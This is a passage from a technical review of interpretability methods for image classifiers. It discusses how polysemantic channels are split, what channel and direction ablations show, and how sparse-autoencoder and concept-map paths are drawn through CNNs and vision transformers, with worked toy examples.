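Gupta and Kumar report that the combined index almost perfectly separated channels in the last stage from their chance baseline, and was higher in that stage than in the one before. This separation may reflect a match with class labels rather than a mixture of concepts. They also found that pasting patches from a group into other images raised the channel's activation more than pasting unrelated patches or patches in shuffled positions. This supports the claim that the channel responds to the contents of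 the patches, but leaves open whether the groups show different concepts.

DUNE, a method by Bağcı and colleagues, splits units in convolutional networks and vision transformers without fixing the number of groups in advance. It clusters input contributions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups, determines their number from the data, and leaves out doubtful cases. DUNE uses no class labels and compares single positions in an image instead of whole photographs. This removes two limitations of the test by Hesse and colleagues, which needs labelled classes and considers only two at a time.

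DUNE then replaces the unit with one subunit per group and divides every incoming weight among them. If a lower unit contributes much more to one group, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. If no group stands out, the subunits share the weight equally, so a weight of 6 becomes three weights of 2. The subunits always add up to the original unit, without a residual channel. Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits respond to more coherent sets of images than the original units do, and that DUNE matches or outperforms other methods on coherence without changing the network's output.

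These are practical advances, but the method still assumes that different concepts have different inputs and that each cluster corresponds to a concept. It also sets the margin for assigning weights so that each subunit responds most to its own cluster and least to the others, which raises the same concern as ρ. *MonoQPM* (2026) aims to go further by splitting polysemantic features into concepts that a classifier uses transparently for its predictions. This would make it easier to see which concept supports which class, but we would still need a reason to regard each part of a split feature as one concept.

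### Separate subcircuits in one filter

Comparing only the layer below shows only part of how a channel gets its input. *Pruning for Interpretable, Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) traces a channel's inputs back to the first layer. It uses a version of AlexNet, already an old network at the time, trained to have many weights near zero. This training made the network easier to simplify but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 56.6 to 53.0 per cent.

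They removed kernels, the small blocks of weights that connect one channel to another in the next layer. For a given filter and set of images, they ranked the kernels by how much each contributed to the filter's response and kept only the highest-ranked. The remaining subcircuit preserved the filter's response to those images.

One filter in the fifth layer responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues found these two groups by clustering the whole layer's activations on the 300 image patches that activated the filter most strongly. They extracted a subcircuit for each group. As they removed more kernels, the terrier subcircuit kept responding normally to terriers long after its response to the cylinders had changed, and the cylinder subcircuit did the reverse. They found similar results for a filter that responded to monkey faces and written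 text.

To compare the subcircuits, Hamblin and colleagues reduced each as far as possible while keeping its response to its own images within 15 per cent of the original. They then plotted the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of kernels in every layer. The terrier and cylinder subcircuits shared much of the first layer and diverged after it. The researchers suggest that both use the same early computations, such as edge detection.

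That explanation is reasonable, but the ranking method would produce much of the overlap anyway. In a separate test on 20 filters, subcircuits with a tenth of the kernels included almost all the kernels in the first layer. Any two such subcircuits must overlap heavily there, whatever images they were made for. When Hamblin and colleagues rescaled the ranking within each layer, the subcircuits kept 35 to 60 per cent of the first-layer kernels. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.21 to 0.43 (from the formula for chance overlap).

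Hamblin and colleagues also ran a control that the other methods lack. They mixed the terrier and cylinder patches, split them randomly into two halves, and extracted a subcircuit for each half. These subcircuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the response to the other half as well as to its own. The method therefore does not separate arbitrary groups of images as it separates terriers from cylinders.

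The control leaves open whether the groups must be different concepts, and another experiment in the same work suggests that they need not be. A filter in the fourth layer responded to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues suspected that it detected large and small circles in different ways, so they extracted one subcircuit for an image of a large circle and another for a small one. These subcircuits were also separable. Most people would say that the filter encodes one concept, a circle of any size, yet it passes much the same test as the filter for terriers and cylinders.

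### One concept with different inputs

The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 is a clearer counterexample. Olah and colleagues found that the network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways over three layers. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and the network then combines them in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Such a neuron encodes the same thing whichever way the dog faces, but much of its input comes from different lower neurons in each case. The separation is not complete, because information about some parts of the head also reaches the later neurons by more direct routes.

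Olah and colleagues call a neuron "multifaceted" if it responds to several related cases, like the knives, forks and spoons of a "faceted" unit. Comparing inputs can show that a channel responds to several cases, but deciding whether they are related requires other evidence.

This affects methods that compare individual photographs more than those that compare class averages. PURE clusters a neuron's inputs by photograph, so it could split the dog-head neuron into one virtual neuron for each direction. Averaging by class would usually avoid this mistake, because photographs of most breeds include dogs facing both ways. Suppose the neuron gets all its input from one lower neuron when a dog faces left and from another when it faces right, and the two inputs are equally strong. If half of each breed's photographs show the dog facing left, the two breeds' averages are identical and their similarity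 is 1. If the breeds are skewed equally in opposite directions, the similarity falls below 0.5 only when more than about 79 per cent of one breed's photographs show the dog facing left and the same share of the other's show it facing right.

Classes differ systematically in other ways, such as which parts of an object are prominent. In this invented example, a wheel channel gets its input from two lower channels, one for spokes and one for tyre tread.

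| Activation | Bicycle photographs | Truck photographs |
|---|---|---|
| From spokes | 8 | 2 |
| From tyre tread | 2 | 8 |
| Wheel channel | 10 | 10 |
| New channel with spokes only | 8 | 2 |
| New channel with tread only | 2 | 8 |

The inputs' similarity is (8 × 2 + 2 × 8) / (8² + 2²) = 32/68, or 0.47, the same as for channel 1660. With ρ at 0.5, the method of Hesse and colleagues would give one new channel the spokes and the other the tread, even though the original channel encodes a concept that bicycles and trucks share. Each new channel would respond four times as strongly to its own class, and nothing would be left for the residual channel.

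A value of 0.47 alone therefore cannot establish that channel 1660 encodes two concepts. The claim is convincing because the channel's inputs differ between the two classes and the images show visibly distinct clock parts and cauliflower patterns. Other classes could provide further evidence. A wheel channel should have intermediate cases between bicycles and trucks, such as motorcycles with both spokes and heavy tread. If channel 1660 combines two unrelated concepts, most other images that activate it should have inputs similar to those for either clocks or cauliflowers, with few in between.

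Looking at how later layers use a channel can also help. Part of Olah and colleagues' evidence that certain neurons detect curves is that later neurons use them to build circles, spirals and other curved shapes. If later neurons use the dog-head neuron the same way whichever direction the dog faces, that supports treating both cases as one concept. This evidence is less useful for channel 1660, because almost nothing comes after it except the class scores.

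Comparing inputs can also prevent mistakes that come from relying on appearance. Dreyer and colleagues describe a channel that seems to respond to the triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dog ears. CLIP put the windmills and the dogs in different groups because they are different objects. The inputs from lower channels were more alike, which suggests that the network detected the same triangular shape in both. For other channels, though, photographs of a single class, such as lacewings, had such similar inputs that they formed their own group whether or not the channel responded to something different in them.

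For this reason, Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the groups should reflect what looks different to people or what is different for the network. The semantic reading depends on both criteria. If the network detects the same triangle in windmills and dog ears, the two classes share a feature, but calling it a concept relevant to both requires a description that people would recognise.

### Different concepts with similar inputs

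The opposite mistake can occur when two concepts share a texture. Suppose a channel receives 8 from a lower channel for fur, 3 from one for dog muzzles and 3 from one for coat collars, and then subtracts a constant 9. A furry dog gives 8 + 3 − 9 = 2, and so does a fur coat. Fur alone gives 8 − 9 = −1, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the channel responds to furry dogs and fur coats but not to fur alone.

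The contributions are 8, 3 and 0 for the dog and 8, 0 and 3 for the coat. Their similarity is 64/73, or about 0.88, so by this test the channel would encode one shared concept. That is a mistake, because the test leaves out the constant, which keeps fur alone from activating the channel. Showing the channel a plain patch of fur would reveal this. The patch should activate the channel if fur is what the classes share, but it would not.

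The test by Hesse and colleagues also adds up contributions over all positions, so it ignores how the parts are arranged. If two shapes consist of the same curves in different places, their lists of contributions could be almost identical. Bağcı and colleagues avoid adding up contributions across the image by comparing single positions. But if their lists record only each lower channel's total contribution, they can still miss differences in arrangement within the area a filter covers.

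Superposition in the lower layer causes a similar problem. The test separates A from B perfectly if each class has its own lower channel. But suppose the lower layer also has only four channels and uses the same code as the layer above, with A on channels 1 and 2 and B on channels 1 and 3. If both classes' lower channels contribute equally to the shared channel, the similarity between A and B is 0.5. The test counts a channel as polysemantic only if the similarity is below 0.5, so it would not count this one, even though A and B are unrelated by definition.

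Comparing inputs therefore works best when the lower layer is less polysemantic than the layer above it. Polysemantic neurons become more common with depth in InceptionV1, which suggests this is often true. But Hesse's and Dreyer's methods both look back only one layer, where the channels are unlikely to be much easier to interpret. Looking further back could reveal clearer features, but eventually it reaches edges and colours that almost every class uses.

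## What removing a channel or a direction shows

Ablation sets a channel to zero in the full network to test whether any prediction depends on it. Comparing the channel's inputs doesn't test this, but it can suggest what the channel encodes, for which ablation is much weaker evidence. For example, a channel could encode wheels perfectly even though no class needs it, because the network recognises bicycles just as well from their frames and handlebars.

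### Removing the channels on a path

Wang and colleagues tested their paths by ablation in 2018. In the full VGG-16, they set channels on the path to zero, starting with those that had the largest gates, and left every other channel at its normal strength. Removing the top 1 per cent of the path lowered top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's first choice is right, by 33.84 percentage points, from 70.79 per cent to about 37. Top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses, fell by 26.92 points. The removed channels made up 0.13 per cent of the network's 4,224 channels, or about six. Removing the whole path brought accuracy close to zero.

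This is good evidence that predictions depend on the channels of a path, because the test ran in the full network. However, it is evidence about groups of channels. Each photograph has its own path, and the six channels can differ between photographs, so no fixed set of six needs to be this important to the network.

The test also lacked two controls. Wang and colleagues did not report what happens after removing six random channels from the same layers. This matters because the first layers of VGG-16 have only 64 channels each, and removing an edge-detecting channel there could disturb almost everything that follows. They also reported only overall accuracy, for VGG-16 and, in their supplement, for AlexNet and ResNet-50. To test whether the top channels for a cauliflower photograph are specific to cauliflowers, they needed to remove the same channels and classify clocks, dogs and buses.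 If accuracy fell just as far for those classes, the channels would be necessary for every class.

### Ablation in the four-channel code

A full list of the damage that removing a channel does to every class would still not show what the channel encodes. In the invented layer, six unrelated classes each have their own pair of the four channels, and class A has channels 1 and 2. If channel 1 is set to zero, an image of A activates only channel 2. A then scores 1, the same as D and E, whose pairs also include channel 2. The table gives the result for all six classes and compares it with removing the direction that represents A.

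| Image | Channel 1 set to zero | Direction of A removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, D and E tie at 1 | Every class scores 0 |
| B | B, D and F tie at 1 | B wins, 1.5 to 1 |
| C | C, E and F tie at 1 | C wins, 1.5 to 1 |
| D | D wins, 2 to 1 | D wins, 1.5 to 1 |
| E | E wins, 2 to 1 | E wins, 1.5 to 1 |
| F | F wins, 2 to 1 | F wins, 2 to 1 |

Classes A, B and C have nothing in common except channel 1. Removing that channel harms all three and leaves D, E and F intact. A channel that encoded a concept common to A, B and C could produce the same result, so someone who expected such a concept would take the result as confirmation.

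Removing the channel for a concept that two classes really share can also leave accuracy unchanged. In the other invented layer, cars and buses share a wheel channel, while cars also have a bonnet channel and buses a channel for rows of windows. Without the wheel channel, a photograph of a car scores 1 for "car" instead of 2, and 0 for "bus" instead of 1, so "car" still wins by the same margin. Wheels don't help the network tell cars from buses, so removing their channel lowers accuracy only if some class without wheels then outscores the right answer.

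Removing a direction gives a cleaner result in the four-channel code. The direction of A is (1, 1, 0, 0), so removing it means subtracting the average of channels 1 and 2 from both. An image of A becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), which erases the class. An image of B changes from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0). The scores are then 1.5 for B, 1 for F and at most 0.5 for the rest, so the layer still classifies the image as B. The layer still recognises all five other classes, which correctly suggests that the direction encodes something only A has.

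Because the directions overlap, B, C, D and E now win by 0.5 instead of 1, so they would be easier to confuse in a noisy image. The removal also produces a value of −0.5, but a channel that has passed through a ReLU is never negative. The later layers of a real network would therefore receive an input unlike any they received in training, which could cause some of the damage. Setting the negative value to zero does no harm in this code, since B still wins by 1.5 to 1, but it might not be harmless in a deep network. The calculation also starts from a known direction, whereas in a real classifier researchers would have to find the direction before they could remove it.

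Even for a single channel, the result depends on the replacement value. Channel 1 averages 0.5 over the six classes. If it is set to 0.5 for every image instead of 0, an image of A scores 1.5 for A and at most 1 for any other class, and the layer still recognises all six classes. Three classes therefore need channel 1 when the test sets it to 0, but none does when the test sets it to its average. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found the opposite in networks trained on CIFAR-10, where setting channels to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero, possibly because a channel that is usually silent then sends a weak false signal in every image. A claim that a prediction needs a channel is incomplete without the replacement value.

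### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the channels that respond most selectively to one class are also the ones the network needs most. They measured selectivity with an index:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is a channel's average activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if every class activates the channel equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

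Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to increase the error less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels increased the error no more than removing unselective ones. They warned that trying to understand networks through highly selective units may be misleading.

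Their warning concerns selectivity for classes, and they say they did not test selectivity for features. The difference matters for path membership because the index cannot detect a polysemantic channel. A channel that responded equally to clocks and cauliflowers and to none of the other 998 ImageNet classes would have an index of 0.998 (own calculation), so a high index does not show that a channel has a single meaning.

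Overall accuracy was also too coarse a measure to detect specialised channels. In a network with 365 equally common classes, removing a channel could cut accuracy on one class from 100 to 50 per cent, yet overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.14 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and measured each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

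In an AlexNet trained on Places, one channel in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it for "fountain" and "hot spring". In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel channel lowered accuracy most for classes in which wheels are an important part. More than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer of the Places network caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

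These are the best examples so far of channels that fit the semantic reading. Photographs of beds activate the bed channel, and the classes that depend on it, youth hostels and bedrooms, both contain beds. To check whether such agreement was common, Zhou and colleagues used the concepts that a channel matched best to predict which class its removal would harm most. They were right for 38.67 per cent of the channels in two networks that they had not used to fit the predictor. Guessing evenly among 365 classes would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time, although guessing classes that are often the most damaged would do better. The concepts a channel encodes are therefore a good indication of which class depends on it most. However, the test covers only the most damaged class, so a channel whose class was predicted correctly could also matter to an unrelated class.

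Zhou and colleagues also compared channels with random directions. They rotated the axes of a layer at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated everything back. Removing a channel damaged particular classes more than removing a random direction did. Clustering gate values cannot provide this kind of evidence. But a random direction mixes everything in the layer, so it is a weak baseline. The experiment supports the view that channels carry more specialised information than arbitrary mixtures, but it doesn't show whether a well-chosen direction between the channels would be more specialised than a channel. In the four-channel code, for example, removing a channel harms three classes, while removing A's own direction erases only one.

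Training also affects how much a class depends on any one channel. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with a random half of the last convolutional layer's channels switched off at each step, accuracy fell by 2 per cent. Each class then depended less on any single channel in that layer, and far fewer of the channels matched a concept. A path through such a network could be just as necessary as before, but its individual channels would be harder to interpret.

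*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units were important to most classes, some to specific classes and some to none. A class path can include units of the first two kinds, and only measuring a unit's importance to each class separately can distinguish them.

### Networks trained to be less selective

Removing a channel from a trained network also can't show whether a network needs such a channel to do the task. The rest of the network developed in training with that channel present, so the damage shows only how this particular network came to depend on it. Redundant channels are also a problem because they can stand in for one another. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by training new networks with the channels' average selectivity added to the training loss, using a factor that either discouraged or encouraged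 selectivity.

Discouraging selectivity often did not reduce accuracy. In ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 while accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. In ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at a strong setting ResNet-18's accuracy was only about 25 per cent.

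Networks evidently do not need channels that respond mainly to one class. Distillation Guided Routing would presumably still find a path in one of the less selective networks, because the prediction has to depend on some channels. But many channels on a cauliflower path would respond about as strongly to other classes as to cauliflowers. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training images).

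Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the selectivity had moved from single channels to directions between them by searching each layer for the weighted combinations of channels with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective, so the training had reduced selectivity overall and not just moved it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed about as selective as before, which Leavitt and Morcos attribute to the layers' closeness to the output. Researchers most often look for concepts in these layers, where class information can apparently remain available after single channels have lost it.

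None of this rules out channels that represent parts such as wheels, because a class is not the same as a concept. But *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be misleading. For routing paths, it is safer to conclude that a channel's importance to a class and its preference for that class are separate properties that both need to be measured.

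### Damage to other classes in newer work

Newer experiments include more of the controls that the path ablation lacked. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the top score for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together, and matched these groups to classes. Removing 2 per cent of a layer's channels, chosen from the two groups that best matched the spider class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only selected channels, the network could classify only black widows accurately.

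They ran the comparison for all 1,000 classes, each time measuring the damage to recognition of the target class and of a randomly chosen other class. It took fewer channels to destroy the network's ability to recognize the target class when they chose channels by contribution rather than by activation. The results supply the measurement missing from the older path experiment and show that a small set of channels can be fairly specific to a class.

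Testing one random other class is a poor way to find reused channels, though. Suppose that removing a class's channels reduces accuracy to zero on three unrelated classes and doesn't affect the remaining 996. A random choice would find one of the three only 0.3 per cent of the time, and average accuracy on the other classes would fall by at most 0.3 percentage points. To find reuse, researchers would have to measure the damage to each class separately and look for exceptions. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) presents a method that could reduce the computation this search requires. It estimates how removing individual components, including convolution filters, would change a given prediction. The paper also uses the method to make models "forget" specific classes.

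An experiment on sound comes closer to testing shared units directly. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identified 26 neurons in a general-purpose audio model that were specific to both "classical" and "jazz". Silencing them affected genre classification more than silencing random neurons did, so the shared neurons matter. The result doesn't show whether each neuron responds to the same thing in both genres. A neuron might respond to an instrument that both genres use, or to violins in one and saxophones in the other, and the damage would look the same in either case.

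*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested how pruning a network to keep one skill affects another. The networks were small and processed strings of ones and zeros instead of images. Some bits in each string selected which of the remaining bits to examine, and the network had to report whether the number of ones among those was odd or even. Two of the tasks used nine bits each and had none in common.

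Michaud and colleagues removed as many of the neurons that mattered least to the first task as they could while still being able to restore 98 per cent accuracy on that task with brief retraining. In some networks this also destroyed the second task, as one would hope if each task had its own neurons. In others, brief retraining could bring back part of the second task, so the surviving neurons still carried some of it. Networks with the same architecture and kind of data differed in this way depending on their random starting point and width. Some neurons were important to subtasks from both groups.

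The two tasks use different bits, but both involve counting ones, so the network could use some of the same components for both. This common operation would not explain why the overlap was strong in some networks and weak in others, because the tasks were always the same. Similarly, if clocks and cauliflowers depend on a common channel in one trained classifier and on separate channels in another, a similarity between their images cannot fully explain the sharing. A concept may be on channel 12 in one network and channel 300 in another, so comparing networks this way requires testing whether removing any single channel harms both classes.

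### Removing the concept from the image

Zhou and colleagues found a channel in AlexNet that responded to trade signs on white backgrounds. Removing it did the most damage to "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". Tow trucks and pop bottles are unrelated objects, so the network could be reusing one channel for unrelated concepts. It could also be using the lettering painted on the trucks and printed on the bottles, which would be a feature the two classes of photographs share. Editing the photographs while leaving the network intact is a more direct test of what a channel encodes.

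Painting out the lettering in the photographs of bottles and trucks would help show whether the channel responds to lettering in both. If its activation falls sharply for both, it does. If the activation falls for the bottles but not for the trucks, the channel must respond to something else in the trucks. If it falls for neither, the description of the channel is wrong. As a control, researchers should also paint over areas of the same size without lettering, because a clumsy edit can lower the activation regardless of what it removes.

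In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used a generative image model to make this kind of edit. Their method proposes a name for what a unit responds to. To check the names in a ResNet-50 trained on Places, they removed the named object from a photograph and kept the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano reduced one unit's activation to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another unit. Sometimes the generative model failed to remove the object or left artefacts, which made it unclear whether the name or the edit was at fault. Removing a whole volcano removes its cone, its smoke and its outline against the sky, so a test of a shared concept would need a smaller edit that changes only the supposed common part.

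An edit can also connect the two questions if researchers measure the class score as well as the activation. In the layer with cars and buses, removing the wheels from a photograph of a car sets channel 1 to zero and lowers the car score from 2 to 1. If we make the same edit but hold channel 1 at its original value, the score returns to 2, so the whole effect of the wheels on the score passes through that channel. If the score stayed at 1, the wheels would affect it by some other route, and the channel's place on the path would need another explanation. If holding the channel also restored the bus score in photographs of buses, that would be strong evidence that both classes use the channel for wheels.

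It would still not show that the channel encodes only wheels, so the test has to include other classes. A channel for lettering should respond to street signs, menus and book jackets. Removing it might not lower accuracy on those images, since the network may recognise a menu in other ways, so activation is the better test here. Photographs without lettering are just as important. If some of them also activate the channel strongly, the next step is to edit those photographs to find out what else it responds to. The search has to be broad, because Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that their method may capture just one meaning of a polysemantic unit, improving the description of that meaning while missing the others.

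## Paths drawn over learned directions, and networks with assigned channels

Testing what the members of a path encode would be much easier if each member had only one meaning. Researchers have tried to achieve this in two ways. Some keep the trained network and draw the path over learned directions instead of channels. Others train a new network that reserves channels, or blocks of channels, for particular classes.

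### Rewriting a layer as a sum of directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations by way of a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. A common version has this form:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x′ = W₂z + b

Here x is the list of activations at one position in the image. The matrix W₁ turns it into the longer list, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the layer, so x′ is a sum of at most k directions, weighted by the entries of z, plus a constant b. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible. Other versions drop TopK and penalize the sum of the entries in z. The learned directions form a dictionary, and learning them requires no class labels or concept names.

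Concept factorisation, a related approach, arranges the activations in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then approximates it as the product of two smaller tables. One lists the directions, and the other lists how much of each direction every position contains. Clustering with k-means is an extreme case, because each position gets exactly one direction, the average of its group. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these approaches with sparse autoencoders on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The autoencoders' directions matched labelled concepts in photographs of scenes better than directions from k-means and two kinds of factorisation on almost all measures.

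To see what changing the unit can do in the invented four-channel layers, suppose the dictionary for the six unrelated classes has one direction per class and the dictionary for vehicles has one direction per part.

| Class | Path in channels | Path in directions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | A |
| B | 1 and 3 | B |
| Car | 1 and 2 | wheel and bonnet |
| Bus | 1 and 3 | wheel and windows |

The overlap between A and B falls from 1/3 to zero, while the overlap between cars and buses stays at 1/3 because both paths still include the wheel direction. The semantic reading requires both results. But the table assumes dictionaries that suit each layer, which an autoencoder would have to learn from activations that are the same in both cases.

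If the training images show only whole cars and whole buses, the sparsity penalty is lower here too with one direction per class. With directions of length 1, describing a car as a wheel plus a bonnet takes two entries that add up to 2, while a single car direction takes one entry of √2, or about 1.41. Cars and buses would then share no direction, although both have wheels.

Images that show the parts separately can prevent this. Suppose the training images also include photographs of wheels, bonnets and windows, each on their own. If the dictionary has only three directions and allows no negative amounts, the sparsest exact description uses wheel, bonnet and windows. With five directions, it can add separate ones for whole cars and whole buses, and using them lowers the penalty. Whether a shared concept stays on both paths therefore depends on the training images and the size of the dictionary.

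Language models show related effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites work in which larger dictionaries replaced one feature with several more specific ones. In other cases, a specific feature, such as one for the word "lion", kept a general feature for words beginning with L from activating where it should.

### Dictionaries for a convolutional classifier

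Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. One neuron in these layers responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split this neuron mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the combined feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. The combined feature weakened and the other two grew stronger.

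This supports the view that the neuron mixes two features, but also shows that the features on a path can depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents such cases as examples, not a systematic test. Another neuron, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. These features are related, so a split into several directions does not establish that a channel is polysemantic.

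Gorton also found a problem with studying only part of a layer at a time. Many layers of InceptionV1 have branches with different filter sizes, and the first dictionaries each covered only one branch, on the assumption that a feature would stay within it. A dictionary for a whole layer showed that many features spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated on the 5×5 branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this kind of analysis to later layers.

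### Selecting a path over directions

Once each layer has a dictionary, researchers can select directions in much the same way as channels. Removing each direction in turn is rarely practical because the dictionaries are so long that it takes too much computation, as *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Most methods instead use gradients to estimate the effect of removing each direction.

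*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this to three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labelled photographs. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a running list of numbers for each patch, to which every layer adds. The researchers trained an autoencoder on this list at each layer. For a given photograph, the method then works backwards:

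1. In the last layer, estimate how much each direction raises the score of the class relative to the average score of all classes.
2. Keep the k most important directions.
3. In the layer below, estimate how much each direction contributes to the score through the directions already kept, and again keep the top k.
4. Repeat this down to the first layer.

Each estimate multiplies a gradient by the difference between the direction's activation in this photograph and its median over the whole dataset. A direction that is equally active in every image therefore has an estimate of zero. This should exclude from the paths some universal members, such as edge detectors, that a method multiplying by the activation itself would include.

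The researchers tested the paths on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the percentage of the class score that a path alone recovers, averaged over paths of different sizes.

| Path | Network trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Selected directions | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Random directions | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |

Short lists of directions clearly reproduce predictions better than short lists of neurons. The reverse test, removing a path from the network, is less informative. In the network trained on labels, removing the selected directions scored 99.6 per cent on a measure of lost performance, but removing random directions scored 78.1 per cent.

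A dictionary with one direction for every class could reproduce predictions well without any directions for parts or other shared concepts, and some directions near the output do respond to a single class. In a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the path runs through directions for green in the early layers, round shapes in layer 6 and round fruits in layer 8. In layer 9, a direction appears that responds only to Granny Smiths, and it dominates from there on. Only the earlier directions could reveal what this class shares with limes or tennis balls.

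The researchers also compared the paths of different photographs and subtracted the overlap expected between random lists, which the older work on class paths had not done. Overlap rose in the later layers for photographs of the same class but remained low for photographs of different classes, as one would expect if directions remove much of the accidental sharing between unrelated classes. But most pairs of ImageNet classes are unrelated, so a low average does not show whether the paths for cars and buses still share a direction for wheels. A better test would start from a general direction, such as one in layer 5 that responds to the foreheads of various animals, and check whether it is on the paths of those animals and missing from others.

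In the path for "freight car", three directions fed the freight car direction, and the researchers interpreted them as graffiti, containers and wheels. Graffiti is common in photographs of freight cars, but a freight car doesn't need to have it. As a more specific test, the researchers removed misleading directions of this kind for seven classes, having found each direction from a single photograph. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent, while a score for telling real members of the class from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904. The interpretations were evidently good enough for predicting the effect of removing the directions, which is stronger evidence than photographs that look alike.

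### Building a concept map for each class

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) build their paths from clusters instead of a sparse autoencoder. In each layer, they divide 50 photographs of a class into segments with similar activations, then cluster the segments across photographs. The centre of each cluster serves as a concept. A connection between concepts in two layers measures how often a small push towards the earlier concept brings the later layer's activations closer to the later concept.

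In VGG-16's map for "tow truck", a wheel concept and an asphalt concept feed into one that the researchers describe as a wheel on the road. To test whether the concepts matter to the network, Kowal and colleagues weakened randomly chosen concepts for 50 classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they weakened random directions. This shows that the clusters capture something the network uses, though random directions are a weak baseline.

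Comparing two classes is harder with these maps because the method handles each class separately. A wheel in the map for tow trucks and a wheel in the map for tricycles are different cluster centres, and researchers have to decide how close the centres must be to count as one concept. Kowal and colleagues used such distances to study a tricycle that ResNet-50 had mistaken for a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebar were closer to tricycle concepts, while the background and collapsible hood were closer to rickshaw concepts. An autoencoder trained on all classes together gives them a common list of learned directions, so researchers can at least read off membership directly.

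The maps also become coarse near the output. In three networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at about 20 around a third of the way through the network and fell to about two in the final layer, usually the object and its background, so parts that two classes share would have to show up in earlier layers.

### How far to trust a dictionary

Hesse and colleagues object that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the network. The vision-transformer study accepted dictionaries that left up to 15 per cent of the variance in a layer's activations unexplained. The unexplained variance may matter a great deal for a particular class.

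Suppose class F makes up 5 per cent of the images in the four-channel layer and the other five classes make up 19 per cent each. If the dictionary has no direction for F and describes every image with a single direction, it leaves only about 8 per cent of the variance unexplained. But its closest approximation to an image of F is another class's direction scaled by half, so it would always misclassify F (own arithmetic). Leaving out rare features adds the least unexplained variance, and superposition relies on features being rare.

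One reply is to keep the error as a separate term, so that x′ plus the error equals x. The network's output then doesn't change, and the error can appear on a path like any direction. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does this, and its path for a feature that detects the left side of objects includes an error term. Including the error makes the gap visible, but that part of the path still has no interpretation.

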